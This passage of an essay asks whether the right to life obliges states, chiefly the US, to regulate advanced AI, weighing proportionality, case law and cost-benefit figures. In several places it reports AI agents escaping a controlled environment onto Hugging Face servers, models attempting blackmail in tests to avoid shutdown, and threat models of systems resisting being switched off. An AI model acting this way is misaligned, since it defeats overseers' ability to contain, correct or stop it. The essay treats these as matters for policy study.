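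The law often leaves a state a wide range of policies between the least it must do to save lives and the most it may do. In 2021 the European Court rejected a complaint that Romania's lockdown had deprived a man of his liberty. In the same year it allowed the Czech Republic to fine parents who refused routine vaccinations for their children and to keep unvaccinated children out of nursery school. Neither decision implies that a government with lighter rules would have violated anyone's right to life.

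### Is "proportionate" a limit at all?

A critic may reply that proportionality only names a judgment that somebody else has to make. If the duty is to do everything proportionate, and a measure is proportionate when a judge thinks it is, then a government cannot know the limit of its duty in advance. Stoyanova herself observes that any consideration can seem relevant to what is reasonable, and that judges can also leave any consideration out. She adds that the European Court speaks of excessive burdens, reasonable steps and a fair balance without explaining whether these differ.

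The problem is worse when the things being weighed are of different kinds. Justice Scalia compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". A ministry can use a value of a statistical life to compare the lives a crash barrier would save with its cost, but no government publishes a price for a week of house arrest. Balancing also raises a democratic worry. In 1968 Terje Wold, a judge on the European Court, objected that weighing rights against the general interest would draw the Court into each country's internal politics.

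One reply is that courts rarely have to weigh a life against a sum of money in the abstract. They compare what the state did with what else it could have done. According to Stoyanova, the applicant usually has to propose a more protective measure, and the state must then explain why it did not take it. This comparison can settle a case without a common scale for lives and money. For example, nobody had to put a value on a life to see that Tyrnauz should have had observation posts, or that the Finnish police should have taken the pistol.

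A light burden on the state can even make up for weak evidence of causation. In Vilnes v Norway (2013), divers in the North Sea had become ill, probably in part because they came up too quickly. The companies they worked for treated their decompression tables, which set how fast a diver should surface, as business secrets. It was doubtful that seeing the tables would have changed the divers' behaviour, since even experts did not yet understand the danger. The Court still found a breach. Stoyanova suggests that it accepted the doubtful link because making the companies disclose the tables would have burdened the state so little.

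Comparing alternatives helps much less when the safer one also costs much more. The observation posts would have given people in Tyrnauz time to run, but a new dam might have saved those who could not. Stoyanova finds that the Court has never specified how much protection a measure must provide. It asks for "adequate" or "effective" protection, but these terms are also vague.

Another reply is that the state has to give reasons. Russia lost the mudslide case largely because it gave none. The same was true in Nencheva v Bulgaria (2013), where fifteen disabled children had died in a state home during a winter of severe shortages, after the home's director had repeatedly asked the authorities for help. A government that calls a measure disproportionate has to say what the measure would have cost and what else it did with the money, so that others can check whether it is consistent. If a ministry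 rejects one crash barrier at £1 million per life saved and builds another at £5 million, it has to explain why.

A duty to give reasons makes it harder for a government to choose a value of life carelessly or keep it secret. The duty does not determine what that value should be, however. Officials can still invent good reasons after making a decision, and a government could consistently apply a value that was far too low.

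The critic is therefore right that proportionality gives no exact limit, but it doesn't follow that there is no limit. A driver doing 70 miles an hour in thick fog is going too fast, even though nobody can say exactly what speed would be safe. Similarly, a state that omits a nearly free precaution against a known danger is at fault, and no state has to adopt a measure that costs $200 million for each life it saves. Between these cases is a wide range in which careful governments can reach different answers, as the American and British transport departments would for many of the same barriers. In that range, a government owes the people at risk an honest calculation and a reason for its decision, but not necessarily the precaution itself.

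## Does AI risk meet the conditions of the duty?

Advanced AI has not killed people on a vast scale, and experts disagree about whether it ever will. A transport ministry can use decades of accident figures to calculate what a crash barrier is worth, but nobody has comparable figures for advanced AI. Some lawyers nevertheless argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate it.

### Two versions of the argument

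The 2023 forum post applies the Human Rights Committee's reading of article 6 to the United States. It first argues that the threat was reasonably foreseeable. A White House plan for AI research, updated that year, listed among the long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The government also knew that OpenAI and other companies were trying to build it. The European Court expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The post considers such rules easy for any government to adopt, and argues that the United States might be in breach because it had not adopted them for AI.

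In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) distinguish risks that certainly exist, risks that are possible but of unknown likelihood, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction caused by AI in the third group. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, although others dispute that, and read it into the right to life, which would require a state to assess the threat from AI and regulate it without waiting for proof. They would also make companies show that their systems are safe before selling them, but they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

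Neither version addresses the burden on the state. Both cite paragraph 116 of *Osman* for the test of what the authorities knew, though the same paragraph contains the burden clause. Druzin and colleagues also quote paragraph 21 of the Committee's general comment on "adequate measures of protection", but leave out its words about disproportionate burdens. They discuss costs earlier in the article, in connection with the precautionary principle, but in the part on positive obligations they mention only a state's margin of appreciation in choosing its measures.

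This omission matters because a reader commented on the forum that such a duty would be very onerous. That objection works only against a duty without limits, and the five conditions limit this one. But anyone who uses the conditions to defend the duty must show that AI meets them. The United States obviously has the means to pass a licensing law, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

In a more recent paper, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) treat the duty as almost settled, though their main question is whether AI systems could have rights of their own and still be subject to shutdown. They say that people have a right to be protected by their governments from catastrophic harm caused by AI, and cite *Osman* and the general comment. On breach, they say only that a failure to protect people may violate international law in some cases. They also leave open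 whether an AI system could count as a "non-state actor", meaning a person or group that does not act for a state. This probably matters little, since the company that built the system is a non-state actor, and the duty also covers natural threats such as mudslides and diseases.

### What governments say they know

Governments have acknowledged the danger. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three years later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

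On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concerns of people in the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He mentioned AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Katanich, in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, connects this with an incident that became public in July, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly controlled environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of these servers and gained full access to one. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents.

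Türk's speech is important politically but adds little to the law, because the High Commissioner has no power to interpret the Covenant for states. In the transcript, UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026), he offers human rights as a way to navigate these issues but does not say that the right to life requires the safeguards he wants. It is also unclear how much he meant by "existential". Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that his office gave disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems as examples. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, a report the office had published in June on what states must do about AI recommends banning systems whose serious risks nobody can reduce, but the dangers it lists are things like discrimination, unlawful surveillance and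 military use.

These statements make it hard for the United States to claim that it wasn't warned. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and a new administration may judge a risk differently from the last one. But what the state knew under the earlier administration still counts, because in international law a state stays the same when its government changes.

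But a state can know of a warning without knowing of a danger. The experts who wrote to the authorities in Istanbul in 1991 identified the rubbish tip, the gas and the precautions nobody had taken. The sentence in the White House plan identifies no system, gives no likelihood and proposes no precaution, so it proves only that officials thought the risk worth mentioning.

### Is a possible catastrophe a foreseeable one?

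Druzin and colleagues say people generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is "non-zero". If a non-zero risk were enough to trigger the duty, the duty would have no limit, because almost every technology has some chance of causing a disaster.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has faced this problem. In 2010 it rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the Earth. She argued that the right to life obliged Germany to act against them. The court replied that she had to explain how the disaster could come about, however large it might be, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. In a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the court had said that if a legislature had to exclude every danger with certainty, it could hardly license any technology.

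People who worry about AI do have an explanation of how it could kill many people. Druzin and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If engineers told a very capable system to minimise human suffering, it might work out that the surest method is to have no humans. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal if it were off. Parts of this account are no longer speculative, since systems have got out of their test environments and some have tried blackmail in tests. But nobody has observed the later steps, in which a system resists every attempt to stop it and many people die.

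The article itself contains a better threshold than "non-zero". In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring companies that mine the deep seabed must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This standard requires some evidence, but less than proof. The woman who feared black holes could not have met it, but the argument about AI risk can, at least since some of the predicted failures began to happen.

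Surveys of researchers are weaker evidence than people often suggest. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people working on language technology, in which over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, but that figure seems to come from a different survey. In that survey, about half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the median answer was 5%.

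Even 5% would be alarming by the standards of industrial safety. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is above the British regulator's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Engineers can base their estimates for a chemical plant on how often valves fail and tanks leak, but the 5% summarises opinions about something that has never happened. It is good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but not of how large the danger is.

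The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts published that February, found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. The report came out five months before the incident at Hugging Face became public. A government that relied on it in December without looking at anything newer would not be exercising due diligence.

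The legal scholar John McGinnis concludes from this disagreement that governments should wait until they know more before regulating AI for existential risk. He points out that the benefits of AI are certain and the threat is not. This is a reasonable argument against a ban but a poor one against requiring companies to test their systems and report what they find, because without such requirements the government may never know more. The European Court made a similar point to Italy about the waste near Naples. If the threat from AI is plausible enough to investigate, as it seems to be, a state has a duty at least to find out how serious it is.

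### Could the risk be "real and immediate"?

The forum post claims that AI would pass even the European Court's stricter test. It cites a dissenting judge who described a real and immediate risk as one that is substantial or significant, and "not remote or fanciful". It argues that, by this standard, the American duty began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because artificial general intelligence then started to seem real to ordinary people and officials.

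That date looks too early. ChatGPT showed that a computer could write fluently about nearly anything, but it gave officials little reason to think that a computer could kill anyone who tried to turn it off. The test is what the authorities should have known at the time, so the incidents of 2026 cannot show that they were at fault in 2022, though they do make it harder to excuse a government that still does nothing.

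The word "immediate" is also hard to apply to AI. The European Court has stretched it to cover methane that had been building up for years and cancers that may appear decades after exposure. In both cases, though, the dangerous substance was already in the ground, whereas the AI system that people fear may not exist yet. According to an official summary, a bill that California considered in 2024 dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

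Druzin and colleagues reply that the Human Rights Committee does not require a threat to be imminent. They cite the case of the Torres Strait Islanders, but the islanders lost their right-to-life claim partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government can use that argument about AI only if it has some idea how much time is left. Australia could use sea-level projections, whereas forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades and have often changed.

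The article also cites, in a footnote, a case closer to AI. In Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland (1997), people living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence. An accident could have killed many of them but was very unlikely. The European Court found that they had not shown a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. The judgment concerned their right to a court hearing, and the Court has since become more willing to act on uncertain dangers. Even so, the judgment suggests that the scale of a possible disaster does not by itself make the risk immediate.

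The argument is stronger for smaller disasters. An AI agent that can break into a software company's servers might also break into a hospital's, and patients could die if the hospital lost its records or its ventilators. This danger doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence or on any theory about the goals of future systems. The people at risk are patients in hospitals whose computers are connected to the internet, a group no broader than the 2.9 million people near Naples. A state that required companies to contain their agents would be acting against this danger and, to some extent, the larger one.

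### Companies at home, victims everywhere

Both versions of the argument include a case that a state owes duties to people abroad. That case matters less when the danger is to everybody, because about 340 million of the possible victims live in the United States. The American government must respect their rights under every test of jurisdiction, including the State Department's. If the right to life requires protection from dangerous companies at all, it requires the United States to protect them from this danger, and doing so would protect everyone else too.

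When the danger is more local, people abroad need a claim of their own. Suppose a criminal uses an American company's model to shut down a power grid in Kenya, and patients on ventilators die. The European Court would probably find that the patients were outside American jurisdiction, because the United States controlled neither Kenya nor them. The Human Rights Committee would ask whether the company's activity had a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on their lives. Such an impact is easier to show if the system attacked the grid by itself than if the criminal directed every step. The Inter-American Court would ask whether the United States had effective control over the activity, which it could have had before the company released the model. Once the company has let people download the model, the state has much less control over what happens.

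Druzin and colleagues say that the duty to people abroad "clearly" covers a threat from AI developed on a state's territory, but this is much less clear than they suggest. They rely on the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion and the Human Rights Committee. Their discussion of cross-border harm does not mention *Duarte Agostinho*, in which the European Court refused to extend the duty to people abroad affected by a state's greenhouse gas emissions, a year before the article appeared.

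The possible victims of AI are as widely scattered as those of climate change. But a safety test in California, like the filter on the copper smelter, costs the same however many people it protects. Also, only a few companies develop frontier AI, whereas greenhouse gases come from nearly everything people do, so a duty to regulate those companies would intrude on a much smaller part of a country's life.

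### What if other countries race ahead?

Governments often say that strict rules at home would achieve nothing because companies elsewhere would build the same systems. If that were true, it would be a good defence under the real-prospect test.

Suppose five companies are trying to build very powerful AI, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of it with disastrous results. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Suppose also that good regulation would halve the 2% risk at each company it covers.

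| Which companies the state regulates | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One of the five | 8.7% |
| Four of the five | 5.9% |
| Four of the five, while the danger from the fifth rises to 6% | 9.7% |

A state that regulated four of the companies would prevent about 39% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. That is more than the 25% chance of saving the threatened woman in the earlier example. A state that regulated only one would still prevent about 10%. A state that hosts leading AI companies therefore has a much weaker case than Switzerland for arguing that its own action would make little difference.

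If the rules slow down the four companies, the fifth may get ahead and take fewer precautions, or hire their engineers. But the last row shows that the risk from the fifth company would have to almost triple, to 5.9%, before the rules did no good. This could happen, and the numbers are only an illustration. In reality the companies copy one another's methods, so their failures would not be independent. Still, a government that relies on the argument about a race should have to explain why its rules would make foreign companies so much more dangerous, not merely point out that those companies exist.

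A state that hosts leading AI companies also bears more responsibility, just as a state that licenses a smelter does. In its judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice said that how much a state must do depends greatly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit such a crime. The same idea would apply to AI. The United States, unlike Malawi, can inspect OpenAI's offices and forbid it to train a model.

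Malawi's government still has a duty to its own people, but its rules would leave the chance of disaster in the table at 9.6%. It can do little except press other governments to act. Countries in between have some influence. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Türk seems to have had such countries in mind when he asked "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" to agree on red lines.

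The race is also a reason to negotiate. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea coast. The Tribunal let the plant open, but said that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to cooperate, and ordered them to exchange information about its risks and work out together how to deal with them. Druzin and colleagues draw the same conclusion for AI. If American rules would do little good without Chinese ones, the United States has to negotiate with China, especially when a leading Chinese party journal has described the danger in much the same terms as American critics of the industry.

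None of this identifies a measure that works. The post proposes licensing, but a licence protects people only if an inspector can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Druzin and colleagues accept that it may be technically impossible to give AI goals that match human values. The table's figures are based on an assumption that regulation halves the danger. A claimant would have to name a particular test, security rule or restriction on training, and give some evidence that it had a real prospect of reducing the risk.

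### Those who reject the argument

For AI, the most important US objection is that the Covenant does not oblige it to protect people from private actors. If the United States is right, the argument fails for Americans as well as for foreigners, however foreseeable the danger and however cheap the precaution. That reading fits the Covenant's wording poorly, but the United States is no longer alone in taking a narrow view. In March 2026 Canada told the Human Rights Committee that article 6 does not require governments to take positive measures when people's lives are at risk. IDPC's *Canada challenged at United Nations over narrow interpretation of right to life* (2026) reports that members of the Committee were surprised.

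Other governments may accept the duty but not want human rights law to be the basis for rules on AI. In July 2026, nearly 170 states took part in the first of the UN's annual meetings on governing AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Their silence suggests that a government making this argument would have few allies, though it doesn't change what a treaty means.

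Yuval Shany, who was in charge of drafting the general comment on which both versions rely, raises a more interesting doubt. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), he warns against stretching and overloading rights that states created for very different purposes. He also thinks it unwise to rely too much on courts and expert committees to adapt old treaties through interpretation. In his view, existing rights are too general to guide anyone who builds or regulates AI, and they don't cover some of its distinctive features, such as decisions that nobody can explain. He proposes a separate bill of rights for AI with seven principles and recommends starting with informal standards, which states can agree on without signing a treaty.

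Druzin and colleagues quote Shany to support their case. During the drafting in 2016, Shany said that states must deal with the causes of a violation, because intervening at the last minute is like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The two remarks are compatible, since one can believe both that the right to life requires early action and that it is a clumsy instrument for regulating a new industry.

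Shany's warning about human rights in general applies better to some parts of the argument about AI than to others. Requiring a state to supervise a dangerous industry on its own territory is an ordinary use of the right to life, which courts have already applied to rubbish tips, reservoirs and asbestos. Applying it to a disaster that experts dispute, caused by a system that may not exist yet, for the benefit of people in every country, stretches the right further. New rights would not solve this problem either. Many of the principles Shany has in mind deal with matters such as bias, transparency and manipulation, and a state could respect all of these and still let a company build something it could not control. Governments might also treat a new document as a reason to ignore the existing duty while they negotiated.

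### An untested claim

No international court or treaty body appears to have decided whether the right to life obliges a state to regulate advanced AI. The nearest the Human Rights Committee has come is paragraph 65 of its general comment, which says that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into use unless their use complies with article 6. That paragraph mostly concerns the duty not to kill. The general comment the Committee is now drafting is about freedom of association, according to UN Geneva (2026). The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has held a hearing on AI and human rights, which TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* describes, but a hearing does not result in a ruling. In the United States, families have sued companies over suicides that they blame on chatbots, as in Raine v OpenAI (2025). Those claims seek compensation from a company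 and do not concern what the government owed.

It would be difficult to bring a case. Nobody would be left to complain after an extinction, so a claimant would have to act beforehand, when everyone is equally a potential victim and nobody has yet been harmed. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and when it ratified the Covenant, it declared that American courts could not apply the main articles directly. According to the forum post, other states can bring a complaint, because the United States has accepted the procedure for that. In those cases, however, the Committee tries to help the two governments reach a settlement and, if that fails, reports the facts without ruling on who is right.

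An advisory opinion is a more promising route. Three international courts gave opinions on climate change in 2024 and 2025, and none needed a victim or the consent of the countries that emit the most. Nobody seems to have requested one on AI and the right to life. The UN General Assembly could request one from the International Court of Justice by a majority vote. AllAfrica (2026) reports that in May the Assembly backed the Court's climate opinion by 141 votes to eight, with the United States voting against. The United States could therefore probably not prevent a request on AI, but it would not have to follow the opinion, because advisory opinions are not binding.

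## How much AI regulation could the duty require?

A court could hold that the right to life obliges states to regulate advanced AI without deciding how much regulation it requires. If the duty applies, the United States would have to adopt the measures whose burden is not too great for the protection they give. Legislators and companies have proposed measures ranging from filling in a form to stopping the industry.

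### From incident reports to a pause

The least burdensome rules require companies to tell the state what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be, so a company with a weak framework may comply by following that framework.

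New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it also gives a new state office the power to make rules. Developers will pay for that office through fees, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year, mostly for eight staff. That estimate was for an earlier draft that still included annual audits, so the final law may cost less. The committee did not estimate what companies would pay. The closest comparison is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected up to 15 companies to spend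 a total of 5,000 hours a year on it. At $100 an hour, roughly the rate Rinehart gives for lawyers, that comes to $500,000 a year.

Industry groups told the department that this estimate was far too low, and Rinehart warns that officials often base such estimates on little more than their own judgement. The highest figure he quotes, from the head of a payments company, is $815,500 a year for each business. Even at that price, fifteen companies would together pay about $12 million a year, which is very little for companies with revenues above $500 million each.

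Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, will require independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each large developer must then hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Nobody yet knows what such an audit will cost, because no developer has had to buy one under the law.

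The Illinois law has a gap that would be easy to close. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face's servers, which seems to have injured nobody, might not have to be reported unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A government that wants to find out how serious the danger is needs to hear about near misses.

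The next step, still only a proposal, would let the government stop a company from releasing or training a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law built on five principles. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the law would cover. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models, and that the government could block both commercial releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company might also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

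A regulator with such powers would not be expensive to run. In January 2026 California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated the cost of a proposed state commission that could certify AI companies and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in what their systems can do. It expected the commission to need tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by companies. It did not estimate how much business the state might lose, and delays could easily cost companies more than the fees. Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before letting a new model do research on future ones, and has put off training its next model from November to January, which is some evidence that short delays are bearable. But a delay that a company chooses may be shorter and better timed than one a regulator imposes.

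Congress has considered drafts of both kinds. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June under which federally licensed organisations would audit developers. The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. Overriding state laws matters for the duty because the Covenant applies to every part of a federal country, so California's law counts towards what the United States is doing. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing comparable in their place, it would need a good reason for removing a precaution that costs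 almost nothing.

A general pause on more powerful models would be the most burdensome measure. Amodei rejects it as neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build such AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

If a law takes 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) off the chance that all 340 million people in the United States die, it prevents 34,000 expected deaths. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.7 million, so preventing those deaths is worth about $466 billion, or $1,370 per person. A reduction of only 0.0001 points (1 in a million) prevents 340 expected deaths and is worth $4.7 billion, or $13.70 per person.

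The same calculation works backwards, from the cost of a measure to how much it would have to reduce the risk. The costs below cover ten years. The first is based on $20 million a year for the companies and their regulators, slightly more than the published figures suggest. The others are guesses: $10 million for each audit of fifteen companies, $5 billion a year for licensing and the delays it causes, and a pause that costs 1% of one year's national income.

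| Measure | Assumed cost | Cut in the risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and published frameworks | $200 million | 1 in 23 million |
| Annual audits | $1.5 billion | 1 in 3 million |
| Licensing | $50 billion | 1 in 93,000 |
| A pause | $290 billion | 1 in 16,000 |

Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, say from 5% to 4.99%, would justify everything in the table, while cutting it by 1 in a million would justify only reporting and audits. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth. Regulators can't measure the cut by counting disasters, as a ministry counts road deaths, because detecting even the larger one would require observing tens of millions of Earths.

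The top of the table is still useful. An official who thinks reporting is not worth $20 million a year must believe that it reduces the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 23 million, and it is hard to see what would justify such confidence. The official might reply that the law could do harm, for instance by reassuring people who ought to be worried. But even if reporting did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, it would be worth the money if it prevented 15 deaths in ten years from smaller disasters, such as an AI agent disabling a hospital's computers.

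Lower down, the uncertainty matters much more. Licensing would need evidence that inspectors can identify the dangerous models, and a pause would need even better evidence. A higher multiple of the kind used in British safety law would only partly make up for missing evidence.

### What economists have estimated

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with COVID-19. In 2020 the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to limit a disease that might have killed 0.3% of its people, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US national income per person, which is about $85,000.

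Jones then builds a model of how much to spend. Its main version assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The model excludes any benefit to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

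These figures look too high even if one accepts the assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each American about $134,000, while the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the value of a life with one year's consumption, although the spending lasts for ten years. By the simpler calculation above, even the first dollar of spending would yield only about 40 cents of benefit. If the risk of extinction were 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the first dollar would yield about two dollars.

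So the result again depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and on another guess about how much spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has tried to spend trillions of dollars on making AI safe, and the cheapest measures in the table are not really spending programmes. A rule that makes companies report escapes might reduce the risk far more per dollar than the average project in Jones's model. Jones's broader point is that protecting people already alive can justify large sums, even without counting future generations, and this does not depend on the exact percentages.

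Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, make the same point about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. Longtermists, who give great weight to the people who may live in the distant future, often argue that governments should do more to prevent human extinction. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more than they do. Such analysis suits the duty to protect life well, because the duty is owed to people within a state's jurisdiction and the analysis can show both when the state should act and when it has done enough.

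### The lives AI might save

None of these sums includes what people would lose if AI arrived later. McGinnis's advice to wait rests partly on his view that the benefits of AI are more certain than the threat. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that governments should support research into safe AI instead of trying to hold the technology back. He thought capable AI could also help people foresee and manage other dangers.

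Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make a broader case against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They warn that strict rules raise costs, reduce competition and keep useful products from the people who need them. For example, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimate in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

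Castro and McLaughlin argue that governments should follow an "innovation principle" and let new products develop, dealing with harms as they appear, because most innovations carry only modest, reversible risks. That reason does not apply to a system that could kill everyone, because a government could not correct the harm afterwards, as it can when it recalls a faulty car.

A more serious objection is that people might die during a delay whom AI would have saved, and someone who believes in a right to life can't ignore those deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress but also says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent only one in ten of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 300,000 more deaths. To make up for them, a one-year pause would have to cut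 the risk of extinction by almost 0.09 percentage points, about fourteen times more than the table requires.

That comparison somewhat overstates the case against a pause. Many of the 300,000 would be old people who gained a few years, whereas extinction would also kill every child. A pause on more powerful models would not stop doctors and chemists from using existing ones, and the full year's delay in cures is only a guess. Even so, the objection is strong enough to defeat a claim that the right to life requires a pause, at least until someone can show that the pause would reduce the risk by roughly that amount. The objection hardly applies to reporting and audits, because they would not delay cures.

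In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the answer can be surprisingly large, because people who would otherwise die of those causes could live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends that work by allowing for a pause to work on safety and for some economic growth without advanced AI. Growth without advanced AI weakens the case for running high risks, because people can still get richer without taking them. The paper treats the choice as one made by a single typical person, but a state would be choosing for everybody, including parents who would never risk their children's lives for a higher income.

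### When precaution makes sense

Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle because banning one danger creates others, and this criticism applies to a pause in AI development as much as to a ban on pesticides. But in *Laws of Fear* he accepts a limited "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks when officials cannot assign probabilities to them. He has developed this principle in later books, including *Averting Catastrophe* (2021).

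The exception is based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is a poor rule for everyday life. Someone who followed it would never cross a road to buy lunch, because being killed by a car is worse than going hungry. Sunstein thinks the rule becomes reasonable when the worst outcome is disastrous, nobody can estimate how likely it is, and avoiding it does not require giving up too much.

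AI seems to meet the first two conditions, although people who trust the surveys would dispute the second. Whether it meets the third depends on the measure. Reporting, audits and probably a narrow power to block models that fail a test are light enough burdens to meet it, but a long pause is not if AI could cure most major diseases. Maximin also gives no clear answer where both options could end in disaster. People who oppose a pause point out that an authoritarian government might build powerful AI first, or that a pandemic might strike that AI could have stopped. So Sunstein's exception supports the same light measures as the arithmetic, without anyone having to invent a probability.

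A more practical argument for beginning with information is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. For this reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Reports and audits may also supply the evidence that a case for licensing now lacks. As the government learned more about the danger, the duty could come to require more regulation or less.

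### Tiny chances of vast harm

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can make the duty unlimited again. Suppose a man writes to the Treasury and threatens to use magic to kill every American unless it sends him $1 million. Nobody can be certain that he is lying. If there was even a 1 in 4 billion chance that he was telling the truth and would keep his word, the official value of a statistical life would make it worth paying him. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A government that reasoned like this would have no money left for ambulances, because anybody can invent a threat.

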